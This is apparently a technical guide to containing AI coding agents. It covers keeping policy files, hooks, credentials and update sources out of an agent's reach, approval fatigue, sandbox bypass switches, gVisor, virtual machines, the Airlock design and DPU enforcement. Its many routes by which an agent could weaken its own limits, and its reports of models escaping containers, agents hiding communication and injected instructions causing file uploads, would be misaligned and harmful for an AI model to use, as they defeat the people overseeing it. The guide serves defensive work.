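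The socket's file permissions determine who may connect. Tenable's *1.2.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, a security checklist item, explains that the socket belongs by default to root and a group named `docker`, so membership in that group amounts to root access. Sharing the socket with a container gives whatever runs inside the same access. Making the shared socket read-only protects the file entry but doesn't restrict the requests programs send through it.

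Docker originally accepted requests over a local network port. It switched to a Unix socket because a malicious web page could make a user's browser send requests to the port. Owners can still turn on network access, which requires encryption and certificates. Docker warns that containers may be able to reach the port even when a firewall blocks other machines.

The software that runs the agent may need the Docker socket even if the agent doesn't. OpenClaw uses the Docker daemon to create its sandboxes, so its gateway, which manages them, effectively has administrator rights on the host and is part of the trusted computing base. OpenClaw tells users never to share the host's socket with an agent's container, and by default it blocks sharing of the folders where the socket normally is.

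The safest choice is to keep the daemon's socket away from the agent. Slides on sandboxing from UT Austin recommend replacing it with a fixed set of supervisor requests. For the failing test, the supervisor could offer one request, "start the test database", and choose the container's contents, shared folders and network access without letting the agent change them. The drawback is that somebody has to add a request whenever the project needs a new service. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening any Unix socket, including those of the container daemon and other local services that might run commands outside the sandbox.

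A **filtering proxy** between the agent and the daemon can pass on some requests and reject others. This works well for harmless requests such as listing containers. Creating a container is much harder to filter, because the dangerous options are part of the same request as the ordinary ones. The proxy has to check every option and reject any it doesn't recognise, including options that a later version of Docker adds. Docker similarly warns that web servers that create containers for users must check parameters with particular care, or a malicious user could have the daemon create any container. A proxy that builds each request from a template is easier to get right than one that removes dangerous options from the agent's request.

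Docker can also run its daemon under an ordinary account, in what it calls rootless mode. An agent that controls the daemon then gets roughly that account's rights instead of root's. If the account is the programmer's, the agent can still reach the programmer's keys and any part of the control set that the programmer can change, so the daemon should run under the agent's own account. Rootless mode depends on user namespaces, so an owner who has restricted those to protect the kernel will have to make an exception.

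**A private daemon in a virtual machine.** If the agent and a container daemon both run inside a virtual machine, the daemon can share only the files the virtual machine can reach. The agent can then have full control of the daemon, which makes this the least restrictive option for projects that build and run many containers. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for AI agents, gives the agent administrator rights inside a small virtual machine and relies on the machine's boundary to protect the host. Folders the owner shares are still exposed. By default, the agent edits the host's copy of the project directly, so the owner shouldn't keep policy files or the supervisor's settings in the project folder.

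## Keeping policy and settings out of the agent's reach

The agent's limits depend on settings, credentials and update mechanisms as well as the policy file, and these are often scattered across system folders, the user's home folder and the project itself. An agent that can write to any one of them may be able to loosen its own limits the next time a program reads it, so moving only the policy file out of the project folder isn't enough.

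### Who should own each part

| Part of the control set | Who should own it | If the agent can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Root or another administrator account | The agent can permit itself any site or folder |
| Start-up settings | Root or another administrator account | The supervisor may load other rules, or never start |
| Update source (the address, signing key and folder for new versions) | The vendor or the organisation's administrators | The next update can replace the enforcement program |
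| Administrator credentials | An administrator, who stores them outside the sandbox | The agent can substitute credentials of its own (being able to read the real ones is just as dangerous) |
| Switches that turn the sandbox off | An administrator, through settings that users can't override | The next command can run without limits |

The owner of a file should own its folder too, because on Linux anyone who can write to a folder can usually replace the files in it.

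Settings often name other files, which need the same protection. An administrator can require every copy of Codex to run certain hooks. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enforces that requirement but doesn't deliver the hook scripts, so the administrator has to install them in a folder that the agent can't change. Claude Code's central policy file can be a symbolic link. Anthropic says Claude Code follows the link even if it leads outside the protected system folder, and only displays a warning. If the agent can change the linked file, it can change the policy.

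Claude Code runs under the user's account, so that account must be able to read the policy file. If an administrator makes the file readable only by root, and no other central policy applies, Claude Code starts without any central policy. The file should be readable by everyone and writable only by an administrator.

Updates matter partly because they fix weaknesses. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off. An agent that could install such a version could exploit this weakness instead of tampering with the policy. An administrator can set a minimum version, below which Claude Code won't start, but this setting has no effect if its value is invalid.

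### Three ways to change a policy

OpenShell fixes its file rules, the agent's account and its system call filter when it creates a sandbox. To change the file rules or the account, the owner has to destroy the sandbox and create another. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026), the file rules are fixed so that the agent can't weaken them during a run. The drawback is that leaving a needed folder out of the rules can interrupt a long task.

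This protects the rules of the running sandbox but not the file they came from. NVIDIA notes that owners can keep the policy under version control and review changes as they would code. This is good practice if the agent can't write to that repository or a person has to approve every change. Otherwise the agent could edit the policy file, and the next sandbox would start with the altered rules.

**Changeable only from outside.** NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that an owner can change OpenShell's network rules with a command, without a restart. This suits network access, because it is hard to predict every site a task will need. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the system restricts who can issue the command.

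Changes to Claude Code's lists of permitted folders also take effect during a session, starting with the next command. This is convenient for the user, but an agent that can write to those settings could benefit from its own changes almost immediately.

When an agent tries to reach a site that isn't in its policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to the operator, who can add the site. The operator therefore doesn't have to predict everything the agent will need. But the agent decides what to request and how often, and an attacker who has misled the agent can influence both.

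A sensible design locks the rules that protect the control set, since a coding task shouldn't need to change them, and allows changes only to the settings for network access and a few extra folders.

### Why only widening needs approval

Removing a permission never gives the agent new actions, so a supervisor can tighten the rules automatically, or even at the agent's own request. The worst result is usually that the task fails.

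Adding a permission may let the agent reach something in the control set, so a person or program that the agent can't control has to approve the addition.

In Claude Code, any settings file, including one in the project, can add a credential file to the list of files that sandboxed commands may not read, but it can't remove an entry that came from elsewhere. Similarly, the command rules that administrators set centrally in Codex can forbid a command or require a prompt, but they can't allow a command, and the most restrictive rule applies.

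Lists that grant access need more care. Claude Code normally combines the administrator's list of permitted sites with the developer's, so a developer can add sites. An administrator can prevent this by turning on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes Claude Code use only the administrator's list.

A broad permission often depends on an exception, as in "any site at this company except the file-sharing service". If a typo makes the exception unreadable, the remaining rule is wider than its author intended. To prevent this, Anthropic's Claude Code withholds the whole central list of permitted sites while any entry in the central list of forbidden sites is invalid.

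Tightening the policy can also give the agent more access if it has a way out of the sandbox. In Claude Code, a stricter file rule could block a command inside the sandbox, and an existing rule could then let the model retry it outside, with no file limits. Automatic tightening is therefore safe only if the agent can't get around the block.

### Approval fatigue

Someone who sees dozens of approval prompts a day may start approving them without reading them, which NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls habituation. The agent then gets whatever it requests, even though the person can still refuse.

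The Red Team recommends asking for approval every time an action would break the sandbox's limits. It rejects the common alternative: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." Under that alternative, the user judges one request, but the approval also covers later ones. Suppose the failing test needs a data file from an outside site. The user allows the connection, and an hour later an injected instruction makes the agent use the same permission to upload the project's source code.

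OpenShell, NVIDIA's own product, doesn't follow this advice for network access. NVIDIA states that an approved site stays in the running sandbox's policy, even after restarts, until the owner destroys the sandbox. Claude Code's ordinary "Yes" allows a site for the rest of the session, and another option allows it in future sessions too.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, comes closer to the Red Team's standard. The agent lists the sites a command needs, and the second model reviews the list along with the command. Approval gives only that command access to those sites, and only while it runs.

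Asking every time could make fatigue worse, so the Red Team also tries to reduce the number of questions. Its guidance has four tiers:

1. Administrators block access to critical files outside the project, and users can't override the block.
2. The agent can read and write freely inside the project, except for configuration files.
3. Administrators permit specific exceptions that a task needs, such as reading one particular key.
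4. The supervisor denies everything else unless the user approves that particular case.

Most of an agent's work falls into the second tier and needs no prompt, so the user should see few enough requests to read each one properly.

Another option is to have a model answer the prompts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a reviewer agent in Codex that reviews only the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. It denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. A model isn't subject to approval fatigue, but hostile text can cause it to make wrong decisions, so it's better suited to reducing the number of prompts than to guarding the control set. The reviewer's instructions belong in the control set too. Administrators can set part of these instructions centrally,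 and the administrators' text takes precedence over the user's.

### Files that trusted programs obey

An agent can stay inside its permitted folder and still change its own limits if a program outside the sandbox follows instructions in a file in that folder. In terms of reach, the file is in R₀ and the program's effects are added in R₁. The nightly backup task was one example, and a developer's machine has many others.

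| Type of file | Program that obeys it | What this can add to the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settings, such as hooks and local tool servers | The agent program, outside its sandbox | Anything the user can change |
| Editor and container settings | The user's editor | Anything the user can change, and the limits of the next container |
| Version-control hooks and settings | Git, when the user next runs it | Anything the user can change |
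| Build and package files | The build tool, run by the user or the pipeline | Anything the user or the pipeline can change |
| Shell start-up files | The user's next terminal | Anything the user can change |
| Written instructions for agents | The next agent session | Anything that session can change |

A supervisor may not notice anything wrong, since the agent has only edited a file it had permission to edit and the effect comes later, in another program. The effect can also spread to other machines. NVIDIA warns that a malicious hook setting in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

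Build files are the hardest to protect, because editing them is part of a coding agent's job. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists `package.json`, which describes a JavaScript project and its dependencies, among the files an agent may edit only with explicit approval. OpenAI and Anthropic don't include build files in their published lists of protected paths, but OpenAI's *Permissions* warns users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package hooks as sensitive, because somebody may later run them outside the sandbox.

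### Repairs for the indirect route

The Red Team's rule forbids the agent from changing agent configuration files, wherever they are stored, even if the user approves. Users have to make any changes by hand.

Claude Code's sandbox comes close to this for shell commands. It blocks writes to the program's own settings, hooks and skills, and to certain editor, shell and Git settings in the project. Anthropic says no permission rule can exempt these files. The protection ends only if someone turns off file isolation altogether.

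The sandbox also has to protect files that don't exist yet, because the agent could otherwise create them. On Linux, Claude Code puts an empty, read-only placeholder where a missing settings file would be. Codex blocks writes to `.codex` and `.agents`, two folders for its settings and extensions, if they exist, so it's safer for the owner of a project without them to create both before the first run.

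Codex makes the entire `.git` folder read-only, so the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. Claude Code blocks changes to Git's hooks and settings but lets the agent commit.

Both approaches have drawbacks. In Claude Code, a Git merge fails if it would replace a protected file, and the model may then offer to retry it outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests approving the retry or running the merge by hand. Either choice bypasses the protection, so the user should first check what the merge would change in the protected files.

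Claude Code's built-in editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Anthropic states that Claude Code automatically approves writes to protected paths only in sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. In other sessions, the user can still approve such a write, which the Red Team's rule wouldn't allow.

**Confining the editor and its helpers.** If the programs that act on project files also run in the sandbox, those files can't give the agent rights it doesn't already have. The Red Team recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, including hooks, skills and tool servers, and running them under a separate account where possible. For Claude Code, this means running the entire program in a container or virtual machine.

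The agent must also be unable to edit the file that defines its container. Many projects keep this file in a folder named `.devcontainer`, which an editor on the host reads when it builds the container. The file can specify which host folders to share and which capabilities to grant, so an agent that could edit it might be much less isolated after the next build. OpenAI's example policy makes the folder read-only.

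**Treating the workspace as untrusted.** Neither repair covers a program that the user later runs on the host. Users should therefore treat a folder an agent has edited like code from a stranger, reading the changes before running the project outside the sandbox and running its tests inside the sandbox where possible. OpenAI recommends starting from a clean version-control state and committing often, which makes the agent's changes easier to isolate and undo.

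Agent programs can also guard against unsafe project settings. Codex may run in read-only mode until the user marks a folder as trusted. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex also ignores project settings that would change the model provider, notifications or activity reports. In Claude Code, a project's settings can't turn off file isolation, so downloading a malicious project doesn't remove that protection.

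### Central settings in Codex and Claude Code

Both products let an organisation set rules that override a user's own settings.

In Codex, administrators can put requirements in a system file, deliver them through device-management software, or publish them from OpenAI's servers. If a user chooses a forbidden setting, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the user. Administrators can also list the permission profiles users may select, and Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions.

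Rules that protect the control set should be requirements rather than managed defaults. Codex applies managed defaults at start-up, but users can change them during the session. On Windows, the file that holds them is in the user's home folder.

Codex saves a signed copy of the requirements it gets from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says that if Codex has no valid copy and can't fetch a new one, it continues without the requirements. This may vary by version, so an administrator should test it or also install a system file, from which Codex takes any requirement the servers don't supply.

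Claude Code's central policy can come from Anthropic's servers, device-management software or a system file. By default, the program uses only the highest-ranked source that contains a policy, though it reads a few settings from all of them. An organisation that adds a server policy could therefore disable most of the rules in its existing files without seeing a warning. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead. The `/status` command lists the sources Claude Code used and the ones it skipped.

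Claude Code won't start if its policy file isn't valid JSON. If a single value is invalid, it generally uses the strictest setting instead. However, it ignores an invalid value for the fail-closed setting `failIfUnavailable`, so that a typo can't lock out a whole company. An administrator who relies on this setting should check that it has taken effect.

A developer with administrator rights can edit the policy file, and so can an agent that gains those rights, for instance through passwordless `sudo`. Device-management software can restore the file on a schedule, but the altered rules may apply until it does. Central settings also apply only to the product they belong to, so another agent on the same machine needs its own policy.

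### Settings that turn the sandbox off

Vendors include ways to bypass the sandbox because some tools don't work inside it and some users already run the agent in a container or virtual machine. Several of the switches below leave part of the protection in place.

| Product and switch | What it does | How an administrator can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: full access mode | Removes the sandbox | Leave it out of `allowed_sandbox_modes` |
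| Codex: approval setting `never` | Removes prompts but keeps the sandbox | Leave it out of `allowed_approval_policies` |
| Claude Code: bypass mode | Removes almost all prompts | Set `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` |
| Claude Code: unsandboxed retry | Runs a blocked command again without the sandbox | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` |
| Claude Code: excluded commands | Runs listed commands outside the sandbox | Block a project's entries (the developer's own can't be blocked centrally) |
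| Claude Code: disabled file isolation | Removes file limits but keeps network limits | Include file rules in the central policy |

Codex's `--yolo` option removes both the sandbox and the prompts. If the central requirements forbid removing either one, they also block `--yolo`.

If the sandbox stays on, the approval setting `never` makes any action that needs more access fail without prompting the user. For unattended work, this is safer than prompts that a user might accept out of habit or tiredness.

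Anthropic warns that bypass mode in Claude Code skips prompts even for writes to Git, editor and agent settings. If the agent is allowed to retry commands outside the sandbox, those retries also run without a prompt. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines.

Excluding a command from the sandbox can reopen the indirect route. If a user excludes a tool that takes its instructions from a project file, the agent can write the file and then run the tool with the user's full rights. Exclusions should be as narrow as possible, and should not cover script interpreters or tools that take instructions from files the agent can edit. If a tool needs only one more folder or site, allowing it in the policy is safer than excluding the tool.

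Administrators may want different rules for different machines, such as allowing file changes on remote development servers but not on laptops. Codex can select the rules by host name, but OpenAI warns that a host name doesn't prove which machine is running the program. Anything that determines which policy applies belongs in the control set, so the agent must not be able to change the host name.

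By default, OpenShell starts the sandbox without limits on the agent's file access if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, and records a serious warning. Setting `compatibility` to `hard_requirement` prevents the sandbox from starting in that case.

### Credentials that control the sandbox from outside

In a cloud deployment, an orchestration system such as Kubernetes decides which containers run, which folders they share and which network rules apply. Someone with the right credentials can remove a network rule, replace the supervisor's program or start an unrestricted container. These credentials belong in the control set, even if the supervisor never uses them.

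One way an agent might reach its policy and settings is through Kubernetes, which by default gives each container a token for its control interface. The token's power depends on the roles administrators have assigned to it. An agent's container usually doesn't need a token, so the owner should turn this default off.

OpenShell always blocks the network address that gives cloud machines their credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve only to that address, but versions before 2.1.284 didn't check for this.

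An agent may be able to change which containers run without holding orchestration credentials itself. Many projects contain deployment files that describe which containers to run, and an automated pipeline applies them with its own orchestration rights. If the agent can edit those files and the pipeline applies them without review, the agent can change whatever the pipeline can. The fix is to have a person approve changes to deployment files and to give the pipeline no rights over the agent's sandbox.

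OpenShell's gateway, which stores policies and manages sandboxes, needs to distinguish users from sandboxes. On Kubernetes, its certificates secure connections but don't identify users. NVIDIA warns that treating them as a shared user identity would remove the separation between users and sandboxes. Part of a sandbox might then be able to issue commands that only its owner should, including changes to its policy. NVIDIA recommends that users log in through the organisation's identity system. The gateway can also accept users without a login, but NVIDIA limits that option to trusted local development or a fully trusted proxy in front of the gateway.

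Codex's cloud service runs a set-up phase that installs the project's dependencies and can use secrets the owner has configured, then removes those secrets before the agent starts. This protects them during the agent's run, but the next set-up phase could still use a file that the agent changed in an earlier run. The owner should therefore review changes to set-up scripts and dependency lists before using them in a new environment that has secrets.

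An organisation's policy may also not apply when the agent runs in the cloud. Claude Code sessions hosted by Anthropic don't read the policy files on a developer's laptop, so administrators have to deliver rules for those sessions through Anthropic's servers. Some kinds of session, such as Cowork sessions, never fetch the rules from those servers, and Cowork sessions that run on Anthropic's machines have no device policy to read either.

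## Kernel, virtual machine or separate machine: where to put the boundary

File permissions and separate accounts protect the control set only while the kernel enforces them correctly. An owner who doesn't want to rely on the agent's kernel can run the supervisor behind a program that imitates a kernel, on the host of the agent's virtual machine, in a second virtual machine, or on separate hardware.

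Each move changes the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that the limits depend on. The supervisor's code is always part of it. The table lists the rest, along with one failure that would be enough to expose the supervisor.

| Where the supervisor runs | Trusted computing base, besides the supervisor | One failure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| On the agent's kernel | The whole kernel, the hardware, and the container daemon if there is one | A kernel flaw that the agent can reach through system calls |
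| On the host, with the agent behind a user-space kernel | The user-space kernel, the host kernel and the hardware | A host kernel flaw that the user-space kernel's own calls can trigger |
| On the host of the agent's virtual machine | The virtual machine software, the host kernel and the hardware | A flaw in a virtual device that the agent can use |
| In a separate confidential virtual machine | That machine's kernel and services, the firmware and the processor | A flaw in the code that answers the agent's file or network requests |
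| On separate network or data-processing hardware | The device's hardware, operating system and services | A flaw in the code that reads the agent's traffic |

### Why a root daemon falls with its kernel

The kernel enforces root's power over other accounts, using records of each process's account and capabilities that it keeps in its own memory. An agent with an ordinary account can't change those records, so a host daemon running as root is safe from it. If a flaw lets the agent write to kernel memory, the agent can change both the records and the daemon's memory. The daemon can't defend itself, because it depends on the same kernel to run, read its policy and write its log.

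Sharing a kernel also puts files at risk. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in a page cache shared by all processes on the machine. Red Hat (2026) explains that a flaw allowing direct writes to this cache would bypass every file permission check. When Red Hat wrote this in July, OpenShell's supervisor and proxy shared a kernel and page cache with the agent, so a kernel attack could have corrupted the enforcement program itself.

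OpenShell's current design solves this problem only if the supervisor runs on a separate machine, because a separate container would still share the host's kernel. Landlock and seccomp limit which kernel functions the agent can use, but they must still allow the ones it needs for ordinary work.

### Designs that accept a shared kernel

Many designs accept this risk because sharing a kernel is convenient and adds little overhead. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard. These servers often run with all of the agent's rights. *AgentBound* runs each server in a container, with access only to the files, network addresses and secrets listed in a manifest, similar to the one in which an Android app declares its permissions. The servers need no changes.

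The researchers generated manifests automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. Enforcing the manifests added 0.6 milliseconds on average. But Abdollahi and colleagues point out that *AgentBound* relies on Docker and the host kernel, so a flaw in either could let a malicious server escape its container no matter how strict its manifest is.

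*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks inside the kernel. Its reference monitor for Linux consists of eBPF programs, small programs that an administrator can load into a running kernel. A person authorises the limits, and both the agent and any policy it suggests are treated as untrusted. The monitor can also attach a "no network" mark that spreads from one process to another, including through files and pipes. This would be hard to imitate with a supervisor outside the machine, which can detect an outgoing connection but not which files the data came from.

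Following data this closely added a median overhead of 12 to 13% in a virtual machine and 36 to 62% on a physical one, across three file-heavy workloads. *Sandlock*'s fixed rules, by comparison, barely slowed a database. The kernel has to check that each eBPF program is safe to load. This checker is also part of the trusted computing base, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite research that found logic bugs in it.

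Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports a test from March 2026 in which leading models escaped from containers that had common configuration mistakes but did not solve the tasks that required breaking the kernel.

### gVisor: a kernel that runs as a program

gVisor is an open-source tool that inserts a second kernel between the agent and Linux. As the blogger pncnmnp describes it, gVisor acts as the kernel for the programs in a container, while Linux treats it as an ordinary application. When the agent makes a system call, gVisor receives it and does much of the work itself, with a narrower set of calls to Linux. A flaw in a Linux function that gVisor never uses is then out of the agent's reach.

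An agent that exploits a flaw in gVisor gains whatever rights gVisor's process has on the host and can then make system calls directly to Linux. Abdollahi and colleagues report that researchers have found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. The owner should therefore confine gVisor as well.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company uses gVisor for the code Claude runs on claude.ai, its chat service. That code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last only for the session.

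Cost is one reason to prefer gVisor to small virtual machines. gVisor (2026), an account of the software's use at the Chinese technology company Tencent, states that small virtual machines have to run directly on physical servers, while gVisor also works inside ordinary rented virtual machines. gVisor also starts faster and uses fewer resources. The account comes from gVisor's own website, but it does describe the main drawback, compatibility. gVisor reimplements Linux's interface, and any difference in behaviour can break a program. Tencent trains agents on projects of every kind, so it had to test compatibility rigorously.

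### Virtual machines

A hypervisor is software that uses processor support to keep a virtual machine within its own share of memory. If the supervisor runs on the host, an agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still controls only that machine. Kata Containers gives container users this isolation by starting each group of containers in a small virtual machine.

The agent still needs a disk and a network connection, which the host usually simulates in software. The host code for each simulated device processes data from the agent, and a flaw in that code could let the agent out. A desktop virtual machine has many of these devices, including a display, while Firecracker, built for cloud services, has very few.

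In September 2026, Schneier reported in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that a tester had concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model skilled at finding security flaws, though the same model had failed to escape from Firecracker.

Small virtual machines have flaws too. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI's models escaped from some of them in security tests, and that the company contributed patches to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the software underneath Docker. Those four projects supply much of the trusted code for the placements described so far.

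A virtual machine doesn't check what the agent sends over a permitted connection. Red Hat (2026) ran one coding agent under three protection set-ups, including Kata without OpenShell. It recommends using the two products together because only OpenShell can catch data leaving the sandbox and only Kata can stop an attack on the kernel.

Anthropic's Cowork illustrates the practical drawbacks of using a virtual machine. Its first version ran entirely inside one, so if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't even help the user fix the problem. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working if the agent became root inside the machine. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four simple.

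Anthropic therefore moved the agent program onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some have to work with programs on the host. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. But the change puts more software on the host, where a bug does more harm.

Companies that used Cowork also lost visibility into activity inside the virtual machine, because their security software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears as a single opaque process. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

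### Airlock's two virtual machines

A supervisor on the host of a virtual machine depends on the host's kernel and hypervisor. In November 2026 Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposed Airlock, a design that removes both from the trusted computing base. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host. Arm, AMD and Intel each have their own version, and Airlock is built for Arm's. The host still allocates memory and processor time, but trusted firmware controls which memory each virtual machine can use.

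Running the agent and the supervisor in one confidential virtual machine would protect both from the host, but it would not protect the supervisor from the agent. Airlock runs each in its own confidential virtual machine.

In the threat model, the attacker may control the agent from the start, and has escaped OpenShell's sandbox and taken over the kernel of the agent's virtual machine. The host may also be malicious and may cooperate with the agent. The trusted computing base consists of the hardware, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, which includes a Linux kernel, OpenShell's supervisor, the policy engines and the logging service. The design also assumes that the user has chosen the right policy.

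The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network card that it can use independently. The firmware gives it one block of memory to share with the supervisor's virtual machine and prevents it from sharing any with the host. Two virtual devices use that block, one for network connections and one for files. Once the firmware has accepted this arrangement, neither the agent nor the host can change it.

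An outside party can verify the arrangement through attestation, in which the platform produces a signed report of the software that a virtual machine started with and the channels it may use. A valid report doesn't prove that the software hasn't been compromised since it started.

OpenShell checks network requests as usual, but the broker and the supervisor run in different virtual machines. The supervisor opens the connection to the broker and refuses connections from the agent's side, so a compromised broker can't open extra channels. If the agent found some other way onto the network, it still wouldn't have the user's credentials.

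File requests go to the supervisor's virtual machine because that machine owns the disk. A policy engine there checks every request from any program on the agent's side, including the broker. OpenShell's Landlock rules remain as an inner layer, but the agent's kernel enforces them, so they would fail if it failed. The policy engine doesn't follow symbolic links out of the shared folder. Any rules the supervisor adds when it starts a sandbox can only narrow the existing ones.

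The file rules depend on which account makes a request, and the engine gets the account number from the agent's kernel. A compromised kernel could presumably send a different number, so the agent may gain the access of the most permissive account in its virtual machine, which could be more than the user's policy allows. An owner can protect sensitive files from this by keeping them out of the shared folder.

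### A log outside the supervisor's control

An agent that took over the supervisor could normally rewrite the log too. Airlock prevents this by copying its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.

The log lists the policies in force, each decision about a file, each connection the agent opens and each connection that leaves the supervisor's virtual machine. To save space, it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record. Each record contains a digest of the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect a missing or altered record. The logging service sends its records to the ledger in batches every two seconds by default. It also sends a signal every ten seconds when nothing happens, because otherwise a broken log would look the same as an idle agent.

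A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger confirms its record, since nobody can undo a connection after it has left the machine. File operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups don't wait. If an attacker took over the supervisor's virtual machine, the last few seconds of those records might be lost, and later records would be worthless because the attacker would control the programs that write them. Everything already in the ledger would survive. Each entry holds only 8 kilobytes of records, though, so in a busy period the ledger keeps just a digest and a count of the overflow.

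### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with Arm's protection existed yet, so the researchers used a software emulator to check that the design worked. They measured its speed on a small Radxa development board, where software imitates the missing hardware protection, so the figures are approximate. They expect real hardware to be faster, mainly because newer chips can deliver signals from the disk and network card without involving the host.

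In the main test, OpenClaw ran each of 12 WildClawBench tasks six times with all of OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine and six times with Airlock. "Local system time" in the table excludes time spent waiting for the model and remote tools.

| Measurement | Single virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% longer |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% longer |
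| One local tool call | 1.04 s | 1.28 s | 23% longer |
| Whole task with the external log | Not measured | 95.0 s | 4% longer than Airlock without the log |

A user would notice the 7% rather than the 33%, because model calls took more than 70% of the total time. With a faster model, the local overhead would be a larger share of the total. The model's behaviour also varied between runs. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps, but local system time per step rose by 28%. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

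Separate tests of the two devices show where the slowdown occurs. Socket throughput, the rate at which data moves between the agent and the supervisor, was 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. Short messages travelled slightly faster, so the loss mainly affects large transfers such as downloads.

With Airlock, most file operations lost at most 14% of their speed. Forced disk writes, in which a program waits until its data is safely on the disk, as databases often do, slowed down more. Their throughput fell by 35%, and each write took 2.5 times as long. Each write has to cross to the other virtual machine and reach the disk, and the program has to wait for the reply.

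Almost all of the delay from the external log comes from new HTTPS connections, which wait 259 milliseconds on average. A task opens about 15 of them, mostly to call the model.

### What Airlock excludes

Airlock doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted service. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The virtual machine's isolation stayed intact, and the network proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs that service to function. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that checks both a request's destination and whose credentials it carries. Airlock would need an equally specific policy to stop a similar upload.

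Some covert channels also remain, such as messages hidden in the timing of requests. Airlock stops the agent from sharing memory with the host, but they still share a processor, and some of the agent's operations still involve the host. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents found a hidden way to communicate with each other.

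The design's guarantees don't cover processor flaws, firmware flaws or physical attacks. Errors in the supervisor's virtual machine are probably the bigger concern, because its code must handle whatever the agent sends. A serious error there could defeat the enforcement and expose the credentials, leaving only the earlier log entries intact.

The host can also delay or stop the agent's work, and whoever controls the disk might replace its contents with an older version. Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype that combines Airlock with an encrypted storage system to detect such a replacement.

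### Enforcement on separate hardware

A data-processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, security software that runs on the company's BlueField-4 DPU. In NVIDIA's design, OpenShell confines the agent on the server's main processor, and Sentry provides an independent check from the card.

A proxy on the card decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with the policy. The card is on the server's only path to the model, so it can inspect everything the agent sends there. It can also cut the agent off, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) lists control of this path and enforcement outside the machine that runs the agent among the principles of its safety platform.

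Traffic alone doesn't show which program made a request, so another part of Sentry reads the server's memory directly. It finds the kernel's records of running processes and compares each program's digest with a list of expected digests. A related product, DOCA Vault, uses this information to decide which processes may open which files.

NVIDIA says that attackers can't tamper with or bypass the card's policies, even if they have compromised the server. This claim is plausible for the policies themselves, since the agent's kernel has no control over the card. It is less convincing for the information those policies use, because an agent that controls the kernel may be able to falsify the process records that the card reads. As with OpenShell's broker, rules about a request's destination and content are therefore more dependable than rules about which program sent it.

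The trusted computing base doesn't necessarily shrink, because it now includes the card's operating system, a full web proxy and a program that can read the server's memory. The server must also have no second network card that would let the agent avoid the checks. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a DPU could replace Airlock's second virtual machine if the design protects data moving between the card and memory, ties the policy to the right agent and leaves no path around the card.

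NVIDIA advertises that the card can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second. That figure describes the card's capacity, not how much Sentry would slow an agent's task. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry requires supported hardware, so it is mainly an option for data centres. A smaller organisation could run its network proxy on a second ordinary computer and give the agent's computer no other connection. This would protect the network policy at modest cost, but the kernel on the agent's computer would still enforce the file rules.

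### Choosing a boundary

Stronger isolation usually requires new trusted code. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines, of which at least 9,400 run in the firmware or in the supervisor's virtual machine. That virtual machine also needs a Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base is still large. But the agent can reach less trusted code than on a shared kernel, where it can try hundreds of system calls, each with many possible arguments. In Airlock, it can send file and network requests through two devices, and the firmware handles a few other operations.

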